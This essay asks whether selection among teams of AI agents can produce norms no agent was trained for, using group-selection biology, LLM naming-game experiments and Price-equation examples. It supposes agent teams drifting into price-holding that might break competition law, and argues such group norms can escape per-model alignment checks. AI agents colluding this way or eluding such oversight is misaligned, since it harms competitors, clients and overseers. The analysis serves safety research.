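# Can selection among populations of AI agents produce norms that no single agent was trained for?

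## The question and the argument behind it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Firms now run such agents in teams. Suppose one firm sets two hundred teams to work selling advertising space and checks each team's earnings every month. It copies the teams that earned the most, along with their instructions and accumulated notes, and shuts down those that earned the least. Nobody at the firm has told the agents how to treat one another or anyone else, yet after a year most of the surviving teams might share a habit. They might pass difficult clients to idle colleagues, which the firm would welcome, or hold their prices for as long as rival sellers' agents hold theirs, which might break competition law. Could selection among teams produce such habits even though no one trained any single agent in them?

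Biologists have argued over a closely related question since the 1960s, under the name of group selection. Group selection is selection through differences in success between groups. Most of the concepts needed for the AI case come from that dispute.

### Agents, teams and copies

The imaginary advertising firm is made of ordinary parts. Each agent is built around a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. On its own, the model turns text into more text and retains nothing from one call to the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how developers add a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools and memory. The agent then works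 in a loop, planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. Its tools may include a computer interface and a web browser, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its memory is mostly stored text that it can consult later. The system prompt is the set of standing text instructions that the model receives before it starts work.

Two agents can therefore share every weight and still behave differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, writes θ for the model's parameters and Σ for everything around the model, and treats the agent's behaviour as the result of both together. The company that develops the model sets θ, first by training it on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent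 gain in agents' skill to reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding. The advertising firm uses θ unchanged, writes prompts, attaches tools and lets memories build up, so whatever it selects lies mainly in Σ.

Operators already routinely run agents in groups. Rijo (2026), in *Agent team*, describes a team as several agents that divide a single goal among themselves, take jobs from a shared list and message one another directly, usually with one agent in charge. His example is a group of 16 Claude agents that built a 100,000-line C compiler. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports that the engineer Clement Pang, speaking at an industry event, described organising agents like a company, with a system prompt for each specialist. Pang's long-running agents can retire after passing what they know to a new agent. Unlike employers of people, operators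 can also roll an agent back to an earlier state, replay it or fork it (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026, *The New Science of Managing Agents*).

How a team works together can matter as much as who is in it. Lattimer and colleagues gave 23 very hard mathematical problems to agents all running on the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents working independently solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that explored alternatives in phases and had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. The success rate is a group-level trait, a property that depends on how the group's members interact and is not the sum or average of what each does alone. The researchers designed the organisation and the agents only had to work within it, so this trait is not yet a norm.

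### Norms, dilemmas and selection

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow because others follow it, expect it or enforce it. A norm is a convention if any of several patterns would work as long as everyone picked the same one, as with which side of the road to drive on. Conventions are comparatively easy to keep because nobody gains by breaking one alone.

Other norms have to hold even though members are tempted to break them. In a social dilemma, each member gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives a two-player example in units of reproductive fitness, which can also be read as earnings. Two cooperators get 11 each, two defectors get 5 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 20 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner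 does (20 against 11, or 5 against 0), yet two defectors get less than half of what two cooperators get.

Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants are copied or kept more than others and pass on their traits. *The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the standard statement of its three conditions. Individuals must vary (variation), the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce (differential propagation), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that make the difference (heredity). The inheritance need not be genetic, and Lewontin expressly mentions cultural inheritance. The individuals don't have to be organisms either. If "individual" is replaced with "population", the same conditions describe how one population comes to outnumber others.

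Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, designed a population of AI agents to meet the conditions. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one version of the market, each answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each output token (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. An agent with average starting habits used 309 tokens a round, so it lost about 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round, having started with 1,000.

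Over ten runs, average use in this market fell to 160 tokens. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although no rule took it into account, because this model's shorter answers are more often wrong. In a neutral condition, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, so the rewording alone does not explain the fall. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none of them can have worked out that careless answers were rewarded.

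This case is like the advertising firm's, but without teams. Pilgrim's agents never interacted with one another, and the trait that spread among them was a trait of individuals. Showing that selection can also produce norms takes a longer argument.

### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Groups of agents have norms that are not the sum of their members' dispositions.
2. Groups differ in these norms and pass them on.
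3. Selection between groups can outweigh selection within them.
4. Someone or something does select among groups of agents.
5. Per-model checks, which are alignment tests that examine one model or agent at a time, miss the result.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, populations of agents will come to follow norms that nobody chose. If premise 5 also holds, those norms are a safety problem. The premises can fail separately, and what still follows depends on which one fails.

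Experiments already support premise 1 in outline. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews one in which populations of language models played a naming game, where players try to agree on a name for something. The populations reached shared conventions without central coordination and developed collective biases that the models did not have individually. These norms emerged from interaction, without selection, and the same can happen in a single team that nobody copies or compares with another. Selection occurs only when there are several teams with different norms and some of the teams multiply. People often confuse the two and treat evidence of emergence as evidence of selection. Emergence alone could still be worrying. If premises 1 and 5 are true and the rest are false, agents will have norms that testers overlook, but nothing will push those norms towards whatever is rewarded.

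Premise 2 requires variation and heredity, in Lewontin's sense, at the level of the group. If all two hundred teams run the same model and drift into the same way of dealing with clients, copying some teams and deleting others won't change how teams deal with clients. If each team has its own customs but these exist only in the running conversation among its members, a new team started from the old prompts won't inherit them, and even the best team's customs will be lost when that team ends. Customs are more likely to be inherited through a team's shared notes and the handover from a retiring agent to its successor, though how faithfully these transmit a norm is an empirical question.

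The payoffs above show why premise 3 matters. Suppose the firm's teams are pairs. A pair of cooperators earns 22, a mixed pair 20, and a pair of defectors 10. If the firm ranks agents individually, defectors from mixed pairs rank highest, with 20 each, and defection spreads. If it ranks and copies whole pairs, pairs of cooperators rank first, though only by a margin of 2. Cooperators keep their advantage even if the firm randomly shuffles the copied agents into new pairs, because at any mix of the two types, a cooperator's pair earns more on average than a defector's. So whether the same agents with the same earnings end up cooperative can depend on whether the firm copies single agents or whole teams. The Price equation, the general accounting tool for such cases, splits the change in a trait into a part between groups and a part within them.

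Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users switched between agents with selfish prompts and agents with collective ones, depending on which did better. Selfish prompts came to dominate every game when groups had 64 members, but collective prompts stayed common in two of the games when groups had four. The paper gives group selection as the likely cause, because a small group has a fair chance of containing only cooperators, and such groups do well enough to offset the losses of cooperators in mixed groups.

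Premise 4 is a claim about the real world. Pilgrim and colleagues regard their bankruptcies as a simple model of how operators already try out prompts, drop those that perform badly and copy the rest. That may well be common, but an operator who keeps the best prompt for each job is selecting agents, and the pairs above show that selecting agents can favour the opposite of what selecting teams would. Selection might also happen without a human controlling the copying, as when agents spread through an open environment.

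Premise 5 is plausible, but it does not hold for every selected trait. An agent tested alone has no colleagues to follow and no one to punish it for stepping out of line, so a norm may not appear. Reid and colleagues make the broader point that the behaviour of complex systems depends increasingly on interactions between agents and less on any one of them. But Pilgrim and colleagues could see what selection had done to their agents by reading their prompts, one of which had acquired the line "Silence is mandatory". Anyone who inspects a single agent can find a norm that is passed on as a sentence in its system prompt, whereas a norm that exists only in what members expect of each other would be much harder to find.

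### What "not trained for" means

"No single agent was trained for" can mean that no training run rewarded the behaviour, that no prompt contains it, or that an agent never displays it when alone. A norm can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A developer might reward agents in training for taking turns, which no agent can do alone. The sentence "Silence is mandatory" appeared in a prompt, but no person had asked for it. A language model had written it, and bankruptcy had eliminated the alternatives.

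Here, a norm counts as not trained for if no training run rewarded agents for following it and no person wrote it into a prompt. Text that arose through copying and rewording counts as part of what agents inherit. Whether an agent displays the norm when alone is a separate question, because including the answer in the definition would make premise 5 true by stipulation.

This sense allows a norm to count even if every agent could describe it on request, since models learn about cartels, queues and returned favours from human writing. It excludes cooperation that occurs because a developer rewarded helpfulness, even if the team benefits. Much of the good behaviour that people observe in groups of agents may come from such training, so anyone who wants to credit it to selection has to rule out training first.

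### Why biologists distrust group selection

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962) that animals keep their numbers below the level that would exhaust their food. He thought they did this through territories, pecking orders and communal displays. An animal that holds back from breeding leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that doesn't, so he concluded that restraint must have evolved because groups that practised it outlasted those without it.

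John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, asked how far this was likely to be true. In a 1997 Web of Stories interview, *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, he recalled that selection between groups could work in his model only if the groups were genetically very uniform inside and different from one another. In the model, that meant each group was founded by one pregnant female. Without such uniformity, groups are vulnerable to what Richard Dawkins later named "subversion from within", in which one selfish mutant in a group of altruists benefits from their help without helping in return, and so outbreeds them.

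In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George C. Williams accepted the logic of group selection but challenged the evidence for it. As Lewontin summarises the case, selection among individuals explains many supposed adaptations of groups, and kin selection, in which a gene spreads because its bearers help relatives who also carry it, explains others, such as alarm calls. Wynne-Edwards had built most of his argument on populations regulating their own numbers, which Williams held does not happen. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a history from the defenders' side, quotes a passage in which Williams agrees that only selection between groups could explain an adaptation of groups, but denies that any such adaptations exist.

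Lewontin added that selection among populations is much slower than selection among individuals, because a population usually outlives many generations of its members. He accepted a few exceptions. The best known is the myxoma virus, which Australia released to control its rabbits. Each rabbit in effect holds a separate population of viruses, and the mosquitoes that carry the virus do not bite dead rabbits. Strains that killed quickly therefore died out with their hosts, and the virus grew milder over the years, even though mildness brought no advantage within any one rabbit.

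Group selection has since recovered some ground. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a review of the controversy, says that biologists in the 1960s rejected the naïve assumption that group selection easily prevails, not the idea that groups can be selected at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, new models and Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles revived the subject from the mid-1970s. The article adds that group selection won over many philosophers of science, while most biologists continued to think in terms of genes. The psychologist Steven Pinker has since argued against applying group selection to human culture as well.

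Lewontin's objection about speed doesn't apply to AI agents, because a firm can shut down a team as fast as it can shut down one agent. Maynard Smith's condition is harder to meet. Using copies of one model makes each team uniform, but it may also make the teams similar to one another.

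## Norms that arise from interaction alone

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. Predators catch the slow deer, so selection among individuals makes each deer faster. The herd gets faster too, but its speed is only the average speed of its members and needs no further explanation. The herd would have a trait of its own if, say, some deer kept watch while the others grazed and all of them fled at the sentries' signal. If every AI agent in a team is honest because its developer rewarded honesty, the team's honesty is like the herd's speed. Support for Premise 1, that groups of agents have norms which are not the sum of their members' dispositions, would have to come from something closer to the sentry example, where the trait depends on how the members interact.

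In *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, Smaldino (2014) reserved the term "emergent group-level traits" for the structured organisation of members who differ from one another. He objected that most models of cooperation treat cooperators as interchangeable, whereas people in real groups have roles and often need help from a particular person. For example, five anaesthetists can't perform an operation, however cooperative they are. Research on cultural evolution had mostly studied traits that individuals pass on, and so overlooked the organisation that may give one group an advantage over another.

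In the mathematical research organisation that Lattimer and colleagues built, some agents explore and others check. It would meet Smaldino's standard, but people designed it. A shared convention is more modest, since everyone in the group does the same thing. It still differs from the speed of a herd of deer, because a deer has a running speed when it is alone, but a single agent has no convention. An agent's behaviour on its own may also be a poor guide to its behaviour among others.

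### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether language models form conventions without being told to. They used the naming game, a standard laboratory model of how people come to agree on words, with populations of 24 agents all running the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents picked a name from a list of ten letters without seeing each other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last five games, with both players' choices and the points it earned, and told it to maximise its own score. The prompt did not mention a population, and agents earned no bonus when the whole population agreed.

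At first most pairs failed to match, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter became more popular than the others, and soon every agent used it. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by the fifteenth round, while populations of the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

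Although all ten letters were equally good, some won far more often than others, and the favourites differed from model to model. This is partly because models have preferences before they play. When the list included the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly opened with A, and populations always settled on A. But agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference among the ten letters in their first game, and their populations still settled on some letters more often than others.

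Ashery and his co-authors traced the origin of one such bias in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The share was 48.7% in the second game, still consistent with no bias, and 56.3% in the third. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and nearly always switched to their partner's letter after a failure, but they favored M when their memories were mixed. Agents that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time. Agents that had failed in the opposite order chose Q only 45% of the time, though without a bias the two rates would be equal. Testing an agent with an empty memory cannot detect this bias, because the agent has no past failures to respond to. Once the bias exists, agents encounter M more often in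 successful games and repeat it, until the whole population settles on M.

The researchers also tried to overturn conventions. They started populations in complete agreement, with every memory full of the same letter, and introduced committed agents that always used the other letter. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% is enough to change a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. A convention that populations tended to reach by themselves took more committed agents to overturn than its rival. Llama 3.1 populations that began in agreement on the less favored letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

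### Why numbers matter

A slight majority in a group can grow until almost everyone follows it. Suppose 52% of agents in a very large population start with the letter M and 48% with Q. In each round, every agent meets three others at random and adopts the letter that at least two of them used. If a share p of the population uses M, the share in the next round is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance of meeting three M users plus the chance of meeting exactly two. Over the first four rounds, M's share rises from 52% to 53.0%, 54.5%, 56.7% and 60.0%, and its margin above 50% grows by about half each round. After ten rounds, M's share is 99.8%.

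In a small group, chance can outweigh a bias toward M. If each of 24 agents has a 52% chance of starting with M, Q will still begin with more users about a third of the time, and by the same arithmetic it will then tend to become the norm. With 10,000 agents, Q would start ahead about three times in 100,000.

Luck alone can produce agreement, even among agents without preferences or rewards. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes a model in which each agent holds a degree of belief in every possible label but can say only one label at a time. An agent evenly divided between "cat" and "dog" must still say one of them. Suppose it says "cat" to a listener who is also evenly divided, and the listener moves a fifth of the way towards what it hears. The listener's belief in "cat" rises from 50% to 60%, which makes it more likely to say "cat" when it speaks in turn.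 If the speaker could convey that it was undecided, the listener would stay at 50%, and neither label would gain an advantage.

Tanaka also derived an approximate probability that a slightly favoured label wins, 1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α. Here N is the number of agents, m the number of labels in each message, h the strength of the tilt and α the fraction of the way a listener moves towards the message it hears. With m = 1, α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, an undecided agent says the favoured label 50.25% of the time. That label then wins in about 60% of groups of 8, 77% of groups of 24 and more than 99% of groups of 100. Experiments with GPT-4o showed a similar effect of group size. The winner varied between "cat" and "dog" from run to run among 8 agents, but was consistently "cat" among 800.

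Flint (named as Ashery in the earlier experiment), Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then measured the effect of group size across four models and eleven pairs of words. They chose socially loaded pairs, such as "man" and "woman", because models were likely to have preferences about them. Running thousands of live models would have cost too much, so they simulated most of the agents. An agent that remembers up to five games with two words can be in 1,365 different memory states. For each state, they extracted the model's probability of saying each word, and the simulated agents drew their words from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched smaller runs with live models. Quadir, who announced the study for City St George's, University of London, reports that group sizes ranged from two agents to a million.

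Interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. Sometimes it amplified them. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often as a group than their individual preference would suggest. Sometimes it created a preference that individuals lacked. Agents running any of the four models started with almost no preference between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his". It could also reverse a preference. A Llama agent alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but Llama groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias regardless of what it remembers, produces only amplification. The other two effects depend on how each model responds to its memories.

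As groups grew, their choices became more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups that reached agreement chose "African" 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. For every combination of model and word pair, populations above a certain size always chose the same word if they agreed at all. That size was two for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

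These results are good evidence that a group's convention can differ from what its members would choose alone, though the setting is narrow. The bias Flint and colleagues measured is a mismatch between individual and group choices, which need not conflict with human values. Every population ran on a single model, and any agent could meet any other, whereas a firm's agents mostly talk to their own team. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the same extracted probabilities to study populations in which a network determines who meets whom.

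In the naming game, nobody gains by saying Q once everyone else says M, so the experiments also show how conventions arise and not how agents come to restrain themselves in a social dilemma. The two situations are more alike if members punish defectors. *In Search of Machine Normativity* draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's point that a norm can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem. In the dilemma described earlier, a fine of 10 for exploiting a cooperator would cut the defector's payoff from 20 to 10, less than the 11 earned by cooperating. Against a defector, defecting still earns 5 rather than 0. General cooperation and general defection are then both stable, and which one a group reaches can depend on its history, as the choice between Q and M does. Someone still has to impose the fine, a burden that no agent in the naming game faces.

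### Emergence is not selection

The conventions in these experiments emerged from many local interactions, without any selection among populations. Nobody copied a successful population or shut down a failing one. Agents collected points, but their scores did not affect whether they were removed or reproduced. Each run ended when the population reached agreement or ran out of time.

Tanaka borrows terms from population genetics, calling the outcome "drift" when luck decides which label wins and "selection" when a bias does. In both cases, labels compete within a single group, and one spreads at the expense of the other. The group itself neither multiplies nor disappears, so this is not selection among populations, though the vocabulary makes that easy to miss.

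By contrast, suppose a firm does close and copy whole teams, and 60 of its 100 teams have settled on M and 40 on Q. If the firm closes 20 teams at random and replaces them with copies of random survivors, M's share may change a little but has no tendency to rise. Now suppose clients find Q confusing, so the 20 teams with the lowest earnings all use Q. After the firm closes them, 60 of the remaining 80 teams use M, and copying survivors at random brings M to about 75 teams out of 100. No agent switched letters in either case. The change came entirely from which teams survived, and it required new teams to inherit the letter of the team they were copied from.

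A norm can therefore be common among teams even if selection never favoured it. If the advertising firm had 200 teams of ten GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", about 144 teams would settle on the same word before anyone had compared their earnings. To show selection, the firm would need a neutral condition, like that of Pilgrim and colleagues, and evidence that the norm's share of teams rose only when the firm copied successful teams. The donor-game experiment by Vallinder and Hughes does include selection, but among individual agents rather than teams, with only the higher-earning half surviving each generation.

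Emergence also determines how much variation selection can act on. With three GPT-4o agents per team, the 200 teams would split about 120 to 80, which is enough variation for selection to replace one norm with the other. With 100 agents per team, only about four teams would differ from the rest. With 1,000, all the teams would share one norm, and the firm could not change it by closing teams.

Human groups often remain different from one another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites the economist Peyton Young on sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages. Within a village, nearly all landowners and labourers divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes. The villages fit Maynard Smith's condition for selection between groups, but this does not show that such selection happened.

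### Are the norms already in the training data?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that anything new emerged. Language models are trained on a huge amount of text about conventions, including published research on the naming game, so interaction may only prompt the agents to reproduce what they learned from that text.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this objection to the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. An agent that can give these answers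 might be reproducing what it learned in training, and its behaviour would look the same as if the convention had arisen spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg also considered agreement trivial, because the simulation's rules push agents towards the last word that matched.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that the models had described a different game. When asked, every model they tested said that it was playing against a single opponent. With two players, the right policy is to keep repeating the first successful letter. In a population, that policy would work badly, because different pairs would first succeed with different letters and then get stuck on them. The agents reached agreement because they did not rigidly follow the advice they gave when questioned. An agent reciting a script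 would also not give up an established convention when a few stubborn partners used another letter.

The reply is persuasive about the particular outcome, because the game is symmetric and general knowledge of coordination gives a model no reason to agree on M in particular. It is less persuasive about the tendency to agree, which a model could easily learn from human text. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students, who have studied such games, reach equilibrium more often than other people do. Having studied the games makes the students' behaviour less spontaneous, but they still coordinate.

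*In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes three tests for a norm, which offer a way to separate the effects of interaction from those of training. Behaviour in the group must become more uniform. That uniformity must depend on agents' power to reward or punish one another, either now or earlier in the same group. Repeated runs under similar conditions must also sometimes end differently. The last test excludes what the paper calls social scaffolding, in which agents influence one another but can reach only one outcome, as when rival trading firms push each other towards the highest speed that technology allows.

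The conventions in Ashery and colleagues' study pass all three tests, though they pass the third only weakly because some letters win so often. Those in Flint and colleagues' study pass in small groups but fail in large ones, where every run ends with the same word. By this standard, a convention can stop counting as a norm when more agents are added. Large groups still meet the looser definition used here, but they lose the variety that selection would need.

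The paper also distinguishes between tendencies that models inherit from training and norms that groups of agents maintain. It discusses an experiment in which a model answered a question correctly when asked alone, but often answered wrongly after reading a list of invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer. No other agent was present to approve or object. The model had inherited conformity from text by people who had reasons to conform. Such tendencies could become norms once real agents reward agreement or punish dissent. In the naming game, however, the experimenters themselves awarded points for matching, so the game shows that models can sustain a norm when something is at stake but reveals little about which norms they would form in ordinary work.

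Whether premise 1 survives the sceptic's objection depends on what counts as a member's disposition. The simulations by Flint and colleagues contain only a rule for pairing agents and 1,365 probabilities for each word pair, all extracted from one model. In that sense the group's convention was already present in the model, and a researcher with the probabilities and enough computing time could predict it. But the convention is not the sum or average of what agents do alone, and for some word pairs it is the opposite. Premise 1 claims only this, so it holds for simple conventions. These experiments provide no evidence about norms that require different members to play different roles, although Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which small groups of agents divided up a task by themselves.

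The objection is a bigger problem for premise 2. If a norm is latent in a model, all teams that run the model will tend towards it, and the premise may fail for lack of variation. Teams could still differ, however. In the mathematical analysis by Flint and colleagues, agreement on the less favoured word is also stable for some models and word pairs, even though large populations that start with empty memories never reach it. A small team could settle on that word by chance and then grow. An operator who copied the team along with its memories could preserve a convention that no new team of that size would reach.

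## When selection between groups outweighs selection within them

A convention like the letter M is easy to keep, but restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that hands a difficult client to an idle colleague may lose the commission and earn less than a teammate that never gives a client away. Restraint can spread only if teams that practise it outdo other teams by enough to offset what restrained agents lose within each team. Premise 3 is that this can happen, and biologists have an equation for working out when.

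### Two groups of a hundred agents

Suppose there are two groups of 100 agents. The first has 80 cooperators and 20 defectors, and the second has 20 cooperators and 80 defectors. An agent's success is the number of copies it leaves, which is 10, plus 10 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if the agent cooperates. In the first group, a defector leaves 18 copies and a cooperator leaves 17. In the second group, a defector leaves 12 and a cooperator leaves 11.

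Cooperators do worse than defectors in both groups. After one round, the first group contains 1,360 cooperators and 360 defectors, so its share of cooperators has fallen from 80% to 79.1%. The second contains 220 cooperators and 960 defectors, and its share has fallen from 20% to 18.6%. Yet in the two groups together, cooperators have risen from 100 out of 200 to 1,580 out of 2,900, or from 50% to 54.5%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the first group, which has most of the cooperators, has grown to 1,720 agents and the second only to 1,180.

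The gain is temporary if the two groups keep growing under the same rule. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 69% after seven rounds. By then 94% of all agents belong to the first group, where the share of cooperators is down to 73% and still falling, and the overall share falls from then on. Cooperators can keep gaining only if some process keeps producing groups with different shares of cooperators.

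### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a general way to do this accounting. *The Price equation program* (2018) traces the method's use for comparing individual and group selection back to Price in 1972 and W. D. Hamilton in 1975.

Let p be the share of cooperators in the whole population and w̄ the average success of all agents. For each group, let P be its share of cooperators and W its average success. After one round, each group's weight in the population is multiplied by W/w̄. If the mix inside each group stayed the same, the new overall share of cooperators would be the average of WP across groups, divided by w̄, so p would change by (average of WP − w̄p)/w̄. The numerator is the covariance of W and P, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when groups with more cooperators do better.

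The mix inside each group does change, however. Give every agent a value x, which is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let w be the agent's own success. After the round, the group's share of cooperators is the average of w × x among its members, divided by W. Multiplying the change in that share by W gives the average of wx minus WP. This is another covariance, now between w and x inside one group, and it is negative whenever cooperators do worse than their groupmates. Adding the two parts gives the two-level Price equation:

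Δp = [Cov(W, P) + average within-group Cov(w, x)] / w̄

Larger groups count for more in all these averages.

In the example, the groups' average successes are 17.2 and 11.8, each 2.7 from the overall average of 14.5, and their cooperator shares are each 0.3 from the overall share. The between-group covariance is 2.7 × 0.3, or 0.81. Inside each group, cooperating lowers success by 1 and the variance of x is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the within-group covariance is −0.16. The two covariances add up to 0.65, and dividing by 14.5 gives a rise of 4.5 percentage points, the same as the head count.

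The equation is true by definition, and a positive between-group term does not prove that selection acts on groups. In their review *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) stress that individual selection can also make some groups fitter than others. Suppose a trait adds 1 to the success of any agent that has it and has no effect on others. Groups with more of these agents will do better, but no agent's success depends on which group it is in. One remedy is contextual analysis, which estimates separately how an agent's success depends on its own trait and on the mix of traits in its group. These effects are −1 and +10 in the example of the two groups, and +1 and 0 for the trait that helps only its bearer.

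The equation also holds for any division of a population into groups, though most divisions have no biological meaning (Frank 2011, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*). An analyst could group AI agents by team, by customer or by the day they started work, and the calculation would be valid each time. Only some of these groups would contain agents that affect one another.

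### How different groups must be

A covariance equals a slope multiplied by a variance, which turns the equation into a usable condition. Let B be the slope of group success on the group's share of cooperators, or how much better an all-cooperator group does than an all-defector group. Let C be the cost of cooperating relative to groupmates. The between-group term is then B times the variance between groups, and the within-group term is −C times the variance within them. Dividing both variances by the total gives F, the between-group share of variation, and 1 − F, the share within groups. Cooperators gain overall if B × F is larger than C × (1 − F), which is the same as

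B/C > (1 − F)/F

In the example, B is 9, because each member of an all-cooperator group gains 10 and gives up 1. C is 1. The variance is 0.3², or 0.09, between groups and 0.16 within them, so F is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. The threshold is 0.64/0.36, about 1.8, and B/C is 9, well above it. With this B and C, cooperators would gain at any F above 0.1.

Frank interprets F as the weight of selection between groups and 1 − F as the weight of selection within them. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) explains that F is also the correlation between members of the same group. For that reason, many biologists regard this kind of group selection as kin selection in other terms. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, add that when costs and benefits are fixed, the threshold is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. They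 also note that F in human groups is generally much larger for cultural traits than for genes.

An operator can shift the balance without changing F, for example by giving each team a fixed share of the computing budget so that every team has the same number of successors regardless of how well it does. B is then zero. Frank models the effect of tightening such limits. In the model, individuals divide their group's output according to how hard each competes, and competition reduces that output. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and settles at 0.64 when F is 0.36. If limits on growth make the group's output only a tenth as sensitive to competition, effort settles at about 0.95 with the same F, so little restraint remains.

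The frequency of each kind of selection also matters. In the example, each round of selection within groups came with one round between them. Suppose an operator replaces agents within each group several times, keeping each group at 100 agents, before letting the more successful group expand. Cooperators finish just above their starting share of 50% with five rounds of replacement per expansion, but below it with six. A firm that replaces individual agents every day and compares teams once a month would be far past that point, if the daily replacements rewarded defection as strongly as the rule in the example does.

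Copying whole teams has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of pairs. Both members of a copied pair leave the same number of copies, even if one has exploited the other, so C is zero and so is the threshold. Any positive B is then enough, as long as the pairs differ. The firm has removed selection within groups, perhaps without intending to. It would return if the firm let agents imitate the highest earner on their team.

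### Random groups and migration

Suppose an operator assigns agents at random to groups of n. Chance alone will make the groups differ a little. If a share p of all agents cooperates, the total variance is p(1 − p) and the variance between groups is p(1 − p)/n, so F is 1/n. The condition becomes B/C > n − 1, so the threshold is 1 for pairs, 9 for groups of ten and 99 for groups of a hundred.

To see what the n − 1 means, suppose a cooperator gives up c to create a benefit b, which all n members of its group share equally. The cooperator gets back b/n, so *The Big Man Mechanism*, a model of how prestigious leaders promote cooperation, defines the net cost of cooperating as c − b/n. Here B is b − c and C is c, so B/C > n − 1 is equivalent to b/n > c. Random groups therefore favour cooperation only when a cooperator gets back more than it gives up, whatever the others do, and such cooperation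 doesn't need group selection. In the example, a cooperator gives up 1 and gets back 0.1, so cooperators would start to decline if the operator assigned all 200 agents to new groups at random.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, collective prompts did better in groups of four than in groups of 64. But F depends on the number of independent founders rather than the group's final size. If k randomly chosen agents found a group and each contributes the same number of copies, F is 1/k. With one founder per group, F is 1 and the threshold is zero, which is why Maynard Smith's model required each group to descend from a single pregnant female.

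Migration reduces F by pulling every group towards the overall average. Suppose a fraction μ of each group's members leave in each round and agents drawn at random from the whole population replace them. The gap between each group's share of cooperators and the overall share is multiplied by 1 − μ, and F by (1 − μ)². Exchanging 10% of members turns groups with 80 and 20 cooperators into groups with 77 and 23, so F falls from 0.36 to 0.29 and the threshold rises from 1.8 to 2.4. Exchanging half instead leaves groups with 65 and 35, which lowers F to 0.09 and raises the threshold to 10. Cooperators then decline because the threshold exceeds the B/C of 9.

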